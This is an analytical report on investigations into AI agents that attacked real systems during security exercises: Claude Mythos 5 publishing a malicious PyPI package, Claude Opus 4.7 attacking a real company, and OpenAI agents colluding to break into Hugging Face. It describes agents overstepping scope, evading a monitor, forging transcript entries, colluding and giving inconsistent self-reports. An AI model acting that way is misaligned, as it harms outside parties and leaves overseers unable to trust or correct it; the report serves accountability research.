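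Each model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. Its instructions didn't list which systems were part of the exercise, but they ruled out internet access, so a model that found itself on the internet had some reason to think the internet was fake.

#### Whether Mythos 5 had the information

Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, saw many signs that the internet was real, including large numbers of real domains and a working payment page. It noted that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. This passage is good evidence that the model had considered the danger, because it wrote the passage long before the upload.

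To test whether the model was discounting evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of it the result of each action without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated about 1% as signs of a real system. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

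The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the copies were answering a direct question and had not been told that there was no internet access. A reasonable agent given that instruction should need more evidence to be persuaded, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose that each sign was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and that the signs were independent. Ten of them would multiply the odds of reality by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which would raise a probability of one in a thousand to about one in two. The signs weren't really independent, since anyone who built one convincing page might well have built the rest. Even so, the model never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, and some of its actions, such as searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, should have seemed odd for any exercise.

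#### When it had it, and how large a risk it saw

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, at about its 70th action, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, at about the 1,400th.

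The verdict depends on which moment counts as the choice. When Mythos 5 adopted the plan, it seems to have been aware that it might harm someone, but by the time it carried the plan out, it may have sincerely believed that it couldn't. A person who talked himself out of a worry in this way would get little sympathy, but under the *Model Penal Code* a sincere mistake can still rule out knowledge. Part of the change also has a more mechanical explanation, since the model twice replaced its long transcript with a summary and its answers shifted each time. The first fall came hundreds of actions before the first summary, so the summaries can't explain it.

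In one exchange, the model put the probability that its target was real at 5%. If it meant this, it was risking an attack on outsiders to complete an exercise, which looks reckless. But when asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated in 56% of such exchanges, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when promised that operators wouldn't read the answer, and 13% of the time without that promise. These answers can't all be honest reports of one stable belief.

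#### Whether the information could affect its choice

Of the four methods, only reruns test this directly. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real just before the model committed to the plan, the share of reruns in which the model mentioned that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its intended environment stayed at about 45%. Adding a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped uploads by that route, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

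The position of the information also mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. An investigator who found such a reminder in a transcript could conclude that the model had read it, but could be much less certain that it could still affect a choice a few steps later.

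The model's activations add little evidence about what it believed. The model explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and for 44 of these, a description of its activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic calls this inconclusive on its own, which is fair because such descriptions often contain invented details.

Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is strange, because in July Anthropic relied on the models' reasoning and drew a conclusion it later withdrew. The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

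#### A belief about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 is a clearer case, because its mistake was about something else. Asked during the attack whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. Asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. The reruns fit these answers:

| Added to the transcript | Reruns in which it acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
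| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Information about permission could change the model's behavior, but further evidence that the company was real did not, which supports the view that the model attacked because it thought it was allowed to. This doesn't clear the model, however. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. If that figure reflects what it believed at the time, it attacked despite that risk.

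The 0% also needs careful interpretation. A single rerun in which a model stops proves that it might have stopped, but no number of reruns can prove that it *would* have. The percentages appear to be fractions of 48 reruns, in which case a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

#### One run and its reruns

A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into a stranger's system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. With a fictitious name in place of the real one, it never stopped. The real name therefore seems to have made stopping only slightly more likely, and the original run was unusual. This doesn't establish that the model stopped because it now knew the company was real, since reruns can show what a model tends to do from a given point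 but not why it did something unusual on one occasion.

This model's behavior is also evidence about whether a safer option was open. When Anthropic gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of finding that its target had gone down. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Both models could still have done nothing, but their makers had made the safest option harder to take than it should have been.

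Another weakness of replaying these incidents is that every replay really is a simulation. Anthropic built an artificial version of the exercise, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In each of those runs, it had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. To test whether a model would stop if it believed the victims were real, a replay has to make it believe something false.

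### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The main puzzle about OpenAI's agents was their motive. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the test, each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

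Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers, which would be the obvious motive. They note that within hours the agents had found a way to compute the secret strings themselves, so they had little need to steal them. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They had also read the paper describing the test, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained in the wrong way, so they would need to fool it.

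The belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings they had computed. So a mistaken belief seems to have been one cause of the attack, though not an excuse for it. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought the results would help the group. At least one agent refused after working out that the others' activity was malicious.

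All of this is inferred from the agents' messages and reasoning, as the explanation that fits them best. The natural test would be to tell the agents that nobody would check their transcripts and see whether they still attacked. Anthropic reran Claude with different information, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't do the same for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind them.

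#### Records that the agents had falsified

The written record contained over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that the record covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. System resets had erased some of the rest.

Some of the remaining records were false. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. The forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones, since a successful forgery would be hard to detect.

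This may make the agents' reasoning more trustworthy, because an agent has less reason to write misleading thoughts if it expects no one to read them. The agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their thoughts, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them.

No one could read so much text in six days on site, and METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The investigators therefore delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it lied to them. OpenAI also limited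 them to publishing thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so others appear only in paraphrase. A paraphrase can easily lose the difference between "this is out of scope" and "this may be out of scope", which matters for a claim about belief.

### What formal methods could have added

Neither inquiry proved anything about what an agent believed. Their firmest findings are about events, such as a model writing a certain sentence before it acted, or a rerun ending differently. The claims that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way, that Opus 4.7 thought it had permission, and that OpenAI's agents wanted to understand the scorer are inferences. The claim about Opus 4.7 is probably the strongest, because its words, its answers and its behaviour in the reruns are consistent with one another.

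Formal methods could have helped most with the falsified transcripts. To forge entries, an agent first had to take steps that were visible in its transcript. An analyst could therefore trust the commands and results recorded before those steps, treat everything after them as possibly false, and use a checker to determine which findings hold in every run consistent with the trusted entries. A finding such as "this agent never touched the stolen data" might then hold in only some of those runs, and the investigators would know which entries it depended on. Modeling such a complicated system would take a lot of work, but the model could be limited to the few agents and events that mattered most.

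Epistemic model checking could have clarified what the Claude models were in a position to know. If the investigators include a perfect replica of the internet among the possibilities, no observation can rule it out, so under the knowledge operator K the models never knew they were on the real internet. The research model did convince itself that it was in a sealed replica. A fairer analysis would include only simulations that somebody could plausibly have built. Investigators could then check whether any test available to the model would have distinguished reality from all of those simulations.

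Checking website certificates, which sites use to prove their identity, may help some models more than others to tell whether the internet they are using is real. A replica can copy a site's certificate, but it can't complete a secure connection with it without the site's private key. The research model found that its connections relied on a genuine certificate authority, which is strong evidence that the internet was real, but it explained this evidence away. Mythos 5 cited an apparently fake certificate as a reason to think that the internet was simulated. Software that intercepts traffic on its way to the real internet can also produce such a certificate, so this test may not have shown Mythos 5 whether the internet was real. An investigator would need to find out whether Mythos 5 had a better test available before blaming it for not running one.
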